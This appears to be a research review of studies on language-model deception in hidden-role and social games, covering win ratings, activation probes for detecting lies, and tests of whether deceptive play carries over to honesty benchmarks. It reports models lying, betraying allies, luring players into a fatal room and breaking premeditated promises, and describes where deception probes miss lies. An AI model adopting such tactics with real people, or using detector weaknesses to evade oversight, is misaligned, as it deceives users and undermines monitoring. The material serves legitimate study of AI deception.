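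Three people rated 392 speeches without knowing the speakers' roles. They gave wolves higher scores for defending themselves at excessive length, presenting themselves as trustworthy, talking about themselves and emphasising emotion. The largest difference, for excessive self-defence, was 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Five language models, given a single speech and a few labelled examples, guessed the speaker's side correctly 61 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

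These results are evidence about how players in a role speak. Cui and colleagues did not check whether any speech was true, and they warn against treating their results as verified lying. In a further test, a text classifier separated the wolf side from ordinary villagers with 88 percent accuracy, but it also separated the good side's special roles from ordinary villagers with 90 percent accuracy. A classifier can therefore reach high accuracy by recognising a player's role, even if no one lies.

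Cui and colleagues also had six models write speeches for the same 200 points in the games, first as a villager and then as a wolf told to speak like a villager. The wolf versions contained more expressions of certainty. The two prompts differed in both the role and the instructions about how to speak, so either could have caused the increase.

### Whether earlier messages help

A message such as "I trust Anna" is hard to judge without knowing what the speaker said about Anna before. *Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) tested whether the earlier conversation helps a model recognise deceptive messages. The test used 2,384 messages from 20 games of Avalon between people, and 18 percent of the messages were labelled deceptive. Avalon is a hard case because players on the good side also lie, for example to protect Merlin.

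Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, classified 37.8 percent of the messages correctly when given each one alone, and 69.5 percent when also given everything said earlier in the game. Both scores are below the 82 percent that labeling every message true would have achieved, though Clay and colleagues present the increase as a significant improvement.

Balanced accuracy, which gives the true messages and the deceptive ones equal weight, barely changed. It was 52.0 percent without the history and 52.5 percent with it, where guessing gives 50. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply the following rates:

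| What the model saw | True messages recognised | Deceptive messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| The message alone | 30% | 74% |
| The message and the earlier conversation | 79% | 26% |

The history made the model much less suspicious but hardly any better at telling lies from the truth. Trusting more messages raised its accuracy because most of them were true. A newer model might make better use of the history. Clay and colleagues also found it hard to label the messages correctly, so labeling errors may hide some of the model's skill.

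Saad and colleagues avoid the labelling problem by assigning each player a tactic before anyone speaks. The 37 tactics include hard lying, truthful misdirection and honest mistakes. A language model then writes a statement that carries out the assigned tactic. The collection has 4,000 of these statements, from 250 simplified games of Avalon. The labels can distinguish a lie from an error and from a misleading truth, which neither self-reports nor a game log can do reliably.

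The drawback is that the models don't really play the game, because the program fixes the result of every quest in advance and approves every proposed team. The models also act out tactics that they might never have chosen. The collection can therefore show what a given tactic looks like when a language model uses it, but not how often models would use it to win.

Saad and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on this material to find the evil players. In 25 new games of the same kind, their best version named exactly the right two players 18 times. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 18, and three other frontier models scored between 12 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 16 (GPT-5.6 Sol). With so few games, even the gap between 18 and 12 could be due to chance.

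The trained detector identified the right pair in 35 percent of the same 20 human games that Clay and colleagues used, compared with 20 or 40 percent for the untrained model, depending on the prompt. Training improved the detector's guesses in individual rounds, but its final verdicts, which are about roles rather than particular lies, were not clearly better in human games.

### Deception Elo

The most cited study of the models' internal activity uses a text-based Among Us sandbox that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso built. Five crewmates and two impostors move between rooms, then hold meetings with three rounds of discussion before each vote. On every turn, a model writes a summary of what it remembers, then its private reasoning, then an action. In one published turn, an impostor moves through a vent to Security, reasoning that faking a wiring task there will give it an alibi.

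The prompt contains the rules but no examples of deceptive play, so Golechha and Garriga-Alonso describe the deception as emerging naturally from the game. The models do have to invent their own lies, but the prompt leaves little doubt that an impostor should deceive. The rules give impostors fake tasks and tell them to choose their words carefully because the others will vote on who the impostor is.

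"Deception Elo" is an ordinary Elo rating based on a model's games as an impostor, with the crewmates' average rating as the opponent's rating. Every model starts at 1,500, and *K*, which scales the rating changes, is 32. "Detection Elo" is the corresponding rating for crewmates.

Both names are a little misleading, because the ratings count all wins, regardless of how they happen. The crew can win by finishing its tasks without identifying an impostor. The impostors win if the game reaches 50 steps, so a slow crew can lose even if it believes no lies. (In *QUACK*, the crew wins when time runs out.) Mirakhor's later Among Us results are another reason for caution, because wins did not track skill at deceiving.

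Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with random mixes of 18 models that were popular in April 2025. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher Deception Elo than the others, but not much higher Detection Elo. Newer models also tended to be better impostors without being better crewmates. The researchers conclude that progress at the frontier improves deception more than detection. In a separate set of 400 games between Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Phi-4, Llama did better as an impostor and Phi-4 as a crewmate.

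Team size could produce much of this gap, because an impostor is half of its team and a crewmate only a fifth. Suppose a team is as strong as the average of its members, and a model is 200 points better than the other players in both roles. The model then raises an impostor team's strength by 100 points but a crew's by only 40. Its Deception Elo will rise far more than its Detection Elo, although it is equally good at both.

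Random variation can easily hide a difference of 40 points. If the models shared the seats equally, each played about 570 games as a crewmate, which gives its rating a margin of error of nearly 30 points. The role gaps measured in later team matches, where one model plays every seat on the majority side, are better evidence and show large differences between models in detection.

### Reading a model's activations

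Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried to detect deception from a model's internal activity. As a model reads or writes, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. In Phi-4, which has 40 layers, each list contains 5,120 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

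P(deceptive) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)))

Here the *x* values are the activations, and training determines the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The researchers recorded Phi-4's activations at layer 20 for the last ten tokens (words or parts of words) of each training example. They trained their best-known probe on examples in which a model was prompted to pretend to be honest or dishonest, then tested it on turns from Among Us, which was not in the probe's training data.

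GPT-4o-mini labeled those turns by scoring each one from 1 to 10 for lying and for deception, with access to the player's role and private reasoning. The probe's AUROC was 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception, so the probe almost always scored a deceptive turn higher than a non-deceptive one.

But the deception label was almost the same as the impostor role, as Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge. An impostor's prompt includes that role, which affects the activations throughout the turn. The probe might therefore detect that a player has instructions to deceive, whether or not the player is deceiving anyone at that moment.

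The score for lying has the same problem, because crewmates almost never lied. If all seven players took equally many turns, crewmates never lied and impostors lied half the time, a probe that recognised only the role would have an AUROC of 0.92 for lying. If impostors lied in 70 percent of their turns, it would have 0.95. A probe that detects only roles might therefore match the actual score of 0.94. A stronger test would check whether the probe separates lies from true statements within impostors' turns alone.

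There is some evidence that the probe detects more than the word "impostor". It was not trained on the game, so it must have learned something that carries over from other settings. In one published pair of turns, its average scores for an impostor and a crewmate diverged clearly as the models began their own reasoning and action. But the probe also reacted to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion".

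The probes failed on ordinary factual questions with right and wrong answers, where no prompt told the model to be dishonest. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the model was not trying to deceive, even when the text contained a false answer. When they gave Phi-4 the beginning of a false answer, it often finished truthfully. For example, when asked what happens to people who cross their eyes for too long, it continued "they will get" with "tired and sore" instead of the myth that they get stuck. The probes therefore seem to respond to a dishonest role or aim, and would probably miss a sincere mistake like those in *QUACK*.

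The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into thousands of features that people can try to label. In a test explicitly about roles, a feature labelled as promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967, and one labelled as representing acts of deception reached 0.851. Several other features with honesty in their labels did no better than chance.

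If these features controlled lying, changing them should make an impostor more honest. In Llama 3.3 70B, small changes had no visible effect and large ones produced nonsense. The features can indicate which role a model is playing, but the experiment gives no evidence that they cause it to deceive.

A probe with a very high AUROC can still miss many lies when false alarms have to be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of AI agents outside games, a probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the false statements when false alarms were limited to 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when the limit was 1 percent.

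Better labels could make probes easier to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues reused the Among Us sandbox to produce some of their training data, but labelled statements by whether they were knowingly false. A probe that learned this distinction could separate an impostor's lies from its true statements, which a role detector cannot do. It still would not be expected to flag a true accusation like Harper's.

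## Whether results hold when the prompt, the opponents or the game changes

A model that wins as a wolf by talking the village into voting out an innocent player has shown that it can deceive at least those opponents. The win might also reflect a willingness to deceive whenever the rules allow it, or a tendency to mislead people elsewhere, for example when reporting on its own work. Most of the games described so far test only the ability to deceive, because the prompt gives the model a role that it can hardly win honestly.

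### Lying with permission

Everyone playing Werewolf knows that wolves lie, so a wolf's lies don't betray anyone's trust in the ordinary sense, and a wolf that confessed would let its partner down. Game designers call a space where players agree to suspend normal social rules the "magic circle", an idea they trace to the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) argue in *LieCraft* that the magic circle undermines evaluations based on games, because a model that recognises a game may behave as players of that game do and not as it would in real use. They add that well-known games have many strategy guides online, so a model may be repeating tactics from its training data.

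The usual reply is that a model has the skill whatever its motive for using it. A model that can turn other players against an innocent one could use that skill outside the game if a user told it to, or if it had some other reason to.

The reply is right that a win proves ability, but only under the conditions of that game. If a model stops winning when the prompt, the opponents or the rules change, its success depended partly on what changed. The reply also doesn't settle whether the model is willing to use the ability or tends to use it. Experiments that change one condition at a time can test both sides of the argument.

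### One model with different advice

*SocialGym* tested how much written advice changes play. GPT-5-mini played Werewolf against itself, and only one side received the advice. Without advice, the wolves won 37 percent of 60 games. They won 67 percent with a playbook the model had written after studying ten of its own games, and 18 percent with one it had written from the rules alone and then revised twice.

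The bad playbook recommended "probe votes", in which a player announces a vote against someone to see who defends that person. Both wolves did this on the first day in 95 percent of games, and the villagers cast 82 percent of their votes against the wolves. In Resistance, a playbook written by the same method called for both spies to sabotage every mission they were on together. This exposed them, and they won 2 percent of their games.

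The wolves' win rate therefore varied by 49 percentage points with the same rules and the same model on both sides. Many published gaps between models are smaller than that. The good advice was also specific to its game. Neither GPT-5-mini nor Qwen3-32B improved on average when using playbooks based on other games. Prompts also affect results outside hidden-role games. Devstral-Small won three times as many Diplomacy games after a change of prompt.

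Results can depend just as much on what the harness shows the players. In *Lies We Can See*, the Minecraft version of Among Us, impostors with a full map won 40 percent of their games. When they could see only what was in front of them, they killed nobody in ten games. GPT-4.1-mini's win rate fell to zero, and Qwen3.6-27B won one game in five because time ran out. Ten games is a small sample, but the lack of kills suggests that the models could not find or reach their victims, so a low score in that version would not measure their ability to lie.

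### Longer games and copies as opponents

John Nash and three other game theorists designed So Long Sucker in 1950. Four players capture one another's chips until one player is left, and nobody can win without betraying an ally. In January 2026, a developer published 162 games of it played by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-32B.

The ranking depended on the length of the game. With three chips per player, games took about 17 turns, and GPT-OSS won 67 percent of them while Gemini won 9 percent. With seven chips per player, games took about 54 turns, GPT-OSS's win rate fell to 10 percent, and Gemini's rose to 90 percent. Kimi and Qwen won none of the long games.

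Gemini's most striking tactic was an "alliance bank". It offered to hold other players' chips, promised to return them, and later declared the bank closed. The developer concluded that short tests underestimate a model's ability to deceive. That may be true, but a longer game also makes it harder to keep track of the board. A person who played against Kimi reported that it lost track of who held which chips. Gemini may have won the long games partly because its opponents were confused, and win rates alone don't show how much this contributed compared with skill at betrayal.

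The developer also counted 107 cases in which a model's private reasoning contradicted its public message. None of these can come from GPT-OSS, because it never used the private field in the 146 games between different models. The method can only detect lies by models that write down what they really intend, so this doesn't show that GPT-OSS is more honest than the others.

Gemini behaved very differently in 16 games against copies of itself. The alliance bank disappeared, and the players instead mentioned 377 times a "rotation protocol" for taking fair turns. Each copy won about a quarter of the games. The developer suggests that Gemini exploits weaker players and cooperates with equals.

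A simpler explanation is that copies of Gemini respond alike. If one proposes taking turns, the others are likely to find the idea reasonable, whereas all four may spot the trick in an offer to look after their chips. Gemini may not have recognised its opponents as equals. The even win rates are also weak evidence of fairness, because four equally good players would each win about a quarter of the games however ruthlessly they played. Each game still had three losers. The result does show that Gemini used the bank in response to particular opponents and not out of fixed habit.

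### A player who wants to be voted out

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who wins only by being voted out, in which case both the village and the wolves lose. In ordinary Werewolf, a villager can do well by voting for whoever seems most suspicious, without thinking about what each player wants, but this strategy fails when there is a Jester. The ten-player game also has two wolves, a Doctor and six Villagers, with no Seer.

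The wolves have the best chance of spotting the Jester because they know who the wolves are. If anyone else acts like a wolf, they have an obvious reason to suspect the Jester. Villagers don't have this information, so they can't tell whether that player is a wolf or the Jester. Every prompt except the Jester's also included a warning not to vote a player out just for looking suspicious.

GPT-4.1's wolves voted for the Jester on the first day in 60 to 70 percent of their games, which helped the Jester win at once. DeepSeek-V3.1's wolves did so in 20 to 30 percent and Llama 3.3 70B's in 30 to 40 percent. The Jester won 55 percent of the 60 self-play games, the village 37 percent and the wolves 8 percent. Each model played only ten games per setting, but GPT-4.1 made the same mistake in a larger rerun that shuffled the roles among the players' names.

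When Mittal replaced the Jester with another Villager as a control, GPT-4.1's village won all 11 games, compared with 35 percent of matching games with the Jester. Mittal concludes that the model plays ordinary Werewolf perfectly and fails only when it has to consider a third player's aims. But GPT-4.1 also played the wolves, who lost all 11 games, so it was a poor wolf even without the Jester. The control is better evidence that the village's perfect record did not require much understanding of the other players, because adding one role made the village lose most of its games.

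All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may avoid the trap. In Patel's Blood on the Clocktower benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's evil team based part of its plan on how it expected the Undertaker to react. Nobody appears to have published Jester test results for models of that generation.

### Letting models choose their side

*LieCraft* measures willingness to defect by letting each player choose a side. Five players go on three missions, and before each one they secretly decide whether to cooperate or defect. Only defectors learn what everyone chose. During a mission, the players add cards to a shared pile, and everyone can see which cards were played but not who played them. After discussion, the cooperators may accuse somebody. Defectors earn a bonus for sabotage if they escape accusation. Even when all five players cooperate, bad luck makes them play enough harmful cards to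 suggest sabotage about 9 percent of the time, so a defector can plausibly deny sabotaging the mission.

Olson and colleagues gave the same rules ten different settings, including a fantasy quest. In a hospital setting, defectors secretly give some patients priority, and at an insurance company they try to get as many claims refused as possible. Another setting reverses the morality, so that the cooperators are carrying out a crime and defecting means going along with undercover police.

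Twelve models, all from 2025 or earlier, played more than 1,000 games. The table gives the percentage of missions on which six of them chose to cooperate:

| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Insurance | Policing | All ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 90 | 99 | 86 | 88 |
| o4-mini | 43 | 39 | 97 | 89 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12 | 83 | 95 | 87 | 78 |
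| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 15 | 100 | 12 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 13 | 23 | 22 | 20 |

The twelve models' average cooperation rate was 60 percent in the fantasy setting and 75 percent in the eight realistic settings that don't reverse the morality. Ten of the twelve cooperated less in the fantasy setting, though Llama 3.3 did so by only one point. This supports the objection about licensed play, since many models behave worse when the setting looks more like a game.

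The objection does not explain all the results. The models still defected on a quarter of the missions in the realistic settings, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on most missions in every setting. Gemma 3 27B cooperated far more on a fantasy quest than as a police officer. Even the realistic settings have cards, points and written rules, so a model could treat defecting in the hospital as a legitimate move. The results show how willingness to defect varies with the story, but not how often a model would cheat in a real hospital.

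The relative sizes of the rewards mattered more than their absolute sizes. Most of the open models hardly changed their choices when Olson and colleagues multiplied every reward by ten, but some did when only the reward for accusing a defector increased.

Models that were more willing to deceive were not always better at it. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected most often but was less successful at it than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rarely defected. In another test, Olson and colleagues altered open models so that they no longer refused requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often but were worse at achieving their goals.

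Olson and colleagues also report that models which accused the right players more often were better saboteurs, with Claude the best saboteur and Gemini the most accurate accuser. *Lies We Can See* likewise found that good impostors tended to be good crewmates. But Claude's score as a saboteur is based mostly on the fantasy and criminal settings, where about 93 percent of its defections occurred. If it played the minimum number of games, it defected only about 50 times, so there is almost no evidence of how well it would deceive in a hospital or a bank.

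### Promises that nothing enforces

Models also deceive in games that have no deceptive roles. In the repeated games of *When Agents Lie*, five players announce their moves in turn over ten rounds. An announcement counts as broken if the final move differs from it, and as premeditated if the player's private plan already differed too:

premeditation rate = broken announcements that the plan contradicted / all broken announcements

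The summary of the results says that the same model ranged from 0 to 98.6 percent broken announcements, but no single model covers that whole range:

| Model | Fewest broken | Most broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

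The incentives explain some of this. In Weakest Link, everybody's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, so misleading the others is rarely useful. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, and each does better by ordering the expensive meal while the others order the cheap one. GPT-5.2 acted selfishly, announcing the cheap meal but ordering the expensive one. It earned 2 points a round, which is what everyone gets if nobody cooperates. Llama broke its announcements almost as often, but harmlessly. It announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, which gave everybody about 3 points.

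In the games where models broke their announcements most often, more than 90 percent of the broken announcements were premeditated. The planning prompt probably contributed to this, because it instructed the model to maximise its own outcome and then included separate questions about what it planned to do and what it would say. Those questions might easily lead a model to announce one thing and do another when it otherwise would not have.

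The models' behavior changed quickly with experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6 percent in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent in each later round. When one Claude played with four GPT-5.2 players, or one GPT-5.2 with four Claude players, both models broke about nine in ten announcements at first. By the fourth round they broke none, because they now announced truthfully that they would order the expensive meal rather than cooperate.

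Results also depended on the opponents. A single Llama player among four Claudes earned 0.02 points a round, while each Claude earned 2.62. Llama tended to believe the others' announcements and order the cheap meal. It did slightly worse when it spoke last, after hearing what everyone else promised.

*The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) extends this work to a simulation in which players gather resources and talk freely. When players planned to deceive, they mostly did so by staying silent, which a test that checks only whether messages are true would miss.

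### A room that only one player knows is deadly

Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, tested newer models in a game where four players each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food and one is the "death room". One player knows which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anybody has this information. A player alone in a food room scores 2 points, two players sharing a food room score 1 each, and larger groups score nothing. A player in the death room loses a point.

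If everyone avoids the death room, the best arrangement puts two players in one food room and one in each of the others. They score 6 points in total, or 1.5 each on average. If the informed player lures somebody into the death room, the remaining three can each have a room and score 2, while the victim scores −1. Deception therefore raises the informed player's average score by half a point and lowers the victim's by 2.5. An honest player can still score 2 by warning the others and negotiating for a room of its own.

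The informed player acted deceptively in 73 percent of 392 runs. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 each did so in all 49 of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 6 percent. Rates ranged from 59 to 100 percent among Anthropic's models and from 6 to 90 percent among OpenAI's. More capable models in the same family were not more honest.

Casey and colleagues use a broad definition that includes staying silent. This matters a great deal for Grok 4.6, which withheld the information or went along with a plan that endangered somebody in 69 percent of its runs, but much less for Claude Opus 5, which proposed the death room to another player in 90 percent of its runs.

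Two one-sentence changes to the prompt had different effects. When all the players learned that one of them knew where the death room was, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. When the informed player learned instead that the room was permanently fatal, only one model changed its behavior. The first result may mean that the models deceived mainly when they expected to get away with it, but that change also invites the other players to ask for the information, which makes honesty the natural response. The second result is troubling if the models took the danger seriously, but they may have regarded death as another way of losing a point, which would easily explain it.

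*Four Bridges* partly answers the objection that these games license deception, because the informed player gets no instruction to lie from the rules or a role. But players still compete for points in a simulated world, so the results measure willingness to deceive within a game, not a tendency to deceive outside it. Pushing Qwen3.6-27B's activations in a direction associated with honesty reduced its deception rate to zero, and training it to stay honest under pressure reduced the rate to 6 percent.

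### Training on some games and testing on others

If the games share a skill, a model that improves at some of them should also improve at others. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained it on Werewolf, Undercover and Insider, a game in which one player secretly knows the word the group is trying to guess. They then tested it on those games and on Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, which they had not trained it on.

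The training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate moves by stronger models in games that they had won. It then learned from its own results. In each update, it held one seat in 36 deals and played each deal eight times, with Gemma 3 27B as the opposing side. Moves became more or less likely according to how the playthrough compared with the other seven:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the deal) / standard deviation for the deal

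Comparing results from the same deal removes much of the luck of the deal, as sharing seeds does in an evaluation. For the tests, the model filled a whole side. These are its win rates:

| Test | Untrained | After imitation | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised games, against Gemma | 33.3% | 56.7% | 81.1% |
| New games, against Gemma | 38.6% | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| Majority side, all six games, against Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
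| Majority side, all six games, against Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Minority side, all six games, against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Minority side, all six games, against Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The improvement on practised games appeared in every run, but the 16-point gain on new games is much less certain. A second run of the same training reached 51.4 percent on new games, then fell back to 38.1, no better than the untrained model. Ten runs of a lighter version of the training averaged 45.8 percent, a gain of about seven points. He and colleagues also reported the main run at the stage where it scored highest on new games, which makes the gain look larger. With further training, its score on practised games rose to 85.6 percent while its score on new games dropped to 44.7.

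Some of what carried over was simple, such as sabotaging nearly every mission as a spy, which works well but takes little persuasion. The model won 196 of its 360 new games, and 110 of those wins came from the 120 games in which it played the spies in Resistance or the Chameleon. After training, its spies sabotaged 98 percent of the missions they joined, up from 64 percent after imitation. When further training brought this down to 60 percent, their wins fell from 52 out of 60 to 27.

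The bottom four rows of the table compare results against Gemma with results against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent the model never met in training. On the majority side, the gain from the second stage was about the same against both opponents. On the minority side, it was 22 points against Gemma and zero against Qwen3.8, so the model had apparently learned to fool Gemma in particular.

The evidence therefore favors a modest shared skill at finding hidden players and coordinating votes. After training, majority-side players cast 64 percent of their votes for a hidden player in the new games, up from 47 percent after imitation. Some of this coordination was crude. In one game of Werewolf, three villagers repeated their Seer's speech word for word, and one of them, Shirley, copied a complaint about people targeting Shirley. The shared skill also has limits, since in a wider set of 17 games the model's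 rating rose in hidden-role games but did not change significantly in bluffing or alliance games.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues had less success when they rewarded models only for winning. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to 0.88 but fell to 0.38 by the end. He and colleagues may have got steadier results because of the imitation stage and the repeated deals. When Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for identifying players' sides in Avalon, its accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 percent. They also taught models to sway votes, but those gains depended more on the exact reward. Both studies found detection easier to teach reliably than influence.

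To check whether training on games made the model more dishonest elsewhere, He and colleagues also tested it on AI-LieDar, a set of 290 conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product. Outright lies fell from 62 percent of conversations with the untrained model to 31 percent with the longest-trained version, while partial lies, such as evasive answers, rose from 22 to 45 percent and truthful answers rose from 16 to 24 percent. The whole gain in truthfulness came from the imitation stage, after which the model answered truthfully 26 percent of the time.

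The model's play changed in a similar way. Its hidden players made fewer statements they knew to be false, but they more often accused players they knew to be innocent. They did so 40 percent of the time after the longest training, compared with 22 percent after imitation. The game record can't disprove such an accusation as easily as a false statement of fact. Practice at winning seems to have made the model more evasive without making it lie outright more often. The experiment is among the few direct tests of a link between these games and behavior outside them, but it covers one small model, and another language model judged the conversations.

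### Honesty tests and other benchmarks

*Lies We Can See* found no significant correlation between 12 models' win rates as impostors and their scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. If winning as an impostor reflected a general tendency to deceive, good impostors should do badly on honesty tests such as MASK. With only 12 models, though, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.6 to be significant, so the comparison could have missed a moderate one.

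Each MASK scenario checks one particular statement, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models often lie about something else or deceive in another way. According to the paper, this limitation is less serious when MASK is used to compare models, as it is here. One would expect no correlation if impostor wins mainly measure ability and MASK mainly measures willingness, but finding none is not strong evidence that they do.

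Game ratings track general ability. Across *SocialGym*'s ten models, ratings in hidden-role games correlated at 0.81 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and at 0.87 to 0.90 with two tests of understanding what other people know and believe. Model size could explain much of these correlations, because the models range from very small to fairly large and larger models tend to do better at everything. The correlations with two tests of respect for private information were only 0.09 and 0.32, too low to distinguish from chance.

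Models that avoided revealing the secret word in Chameleon or the location in Spyfall also tended to do well on PrivacyLens, one of the two privacy tests, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.65. How a model behaves during a game may therefore predict its behavior elsewhere better than whether it wins.

### Games against people

*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) notes that ratings from games between models don't show how the models compare with people. One solution is to have people and models play together, but taking turns to write messages may suit language models better than people, who normally interrupt and react to one another. The paper instead has a model read transcripts of Mafia games and guess who the mafia are, then compares its accuracy on games between people and games between models. This method requires nothing extra of the players, but it measures how well they hide from a language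 model, not from a person.

The few recent studies in which people play with models are small. In *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025), 16 volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with six AI players. The volunteers won 40 percent of their games. An agent trained to speak more persuasively had the highest win rate and received the fewest votes from the human players. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) reports a human win rate of 45.2 percent in a similar test.

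Neither figure measures human skill well, because a person's result depends on the side they are dealt and on their AI teammates. In *CaM-Wolf*'s games between agents, the wolves won far more often than the village whichever model played, so a person who was dealt the wolf role more often would look like a better player. Six of the 16 volunteers in *The Stackelberg Speaker* had also never played Werewolf. The systems they faced are old by current standards, since the agent learned from games between models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

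There appear to be no published results of people playing these games against frontier models released in 2026, so it is unknown whether GPT-6 Astra would deceive experienced human players as well as it deceives other models.
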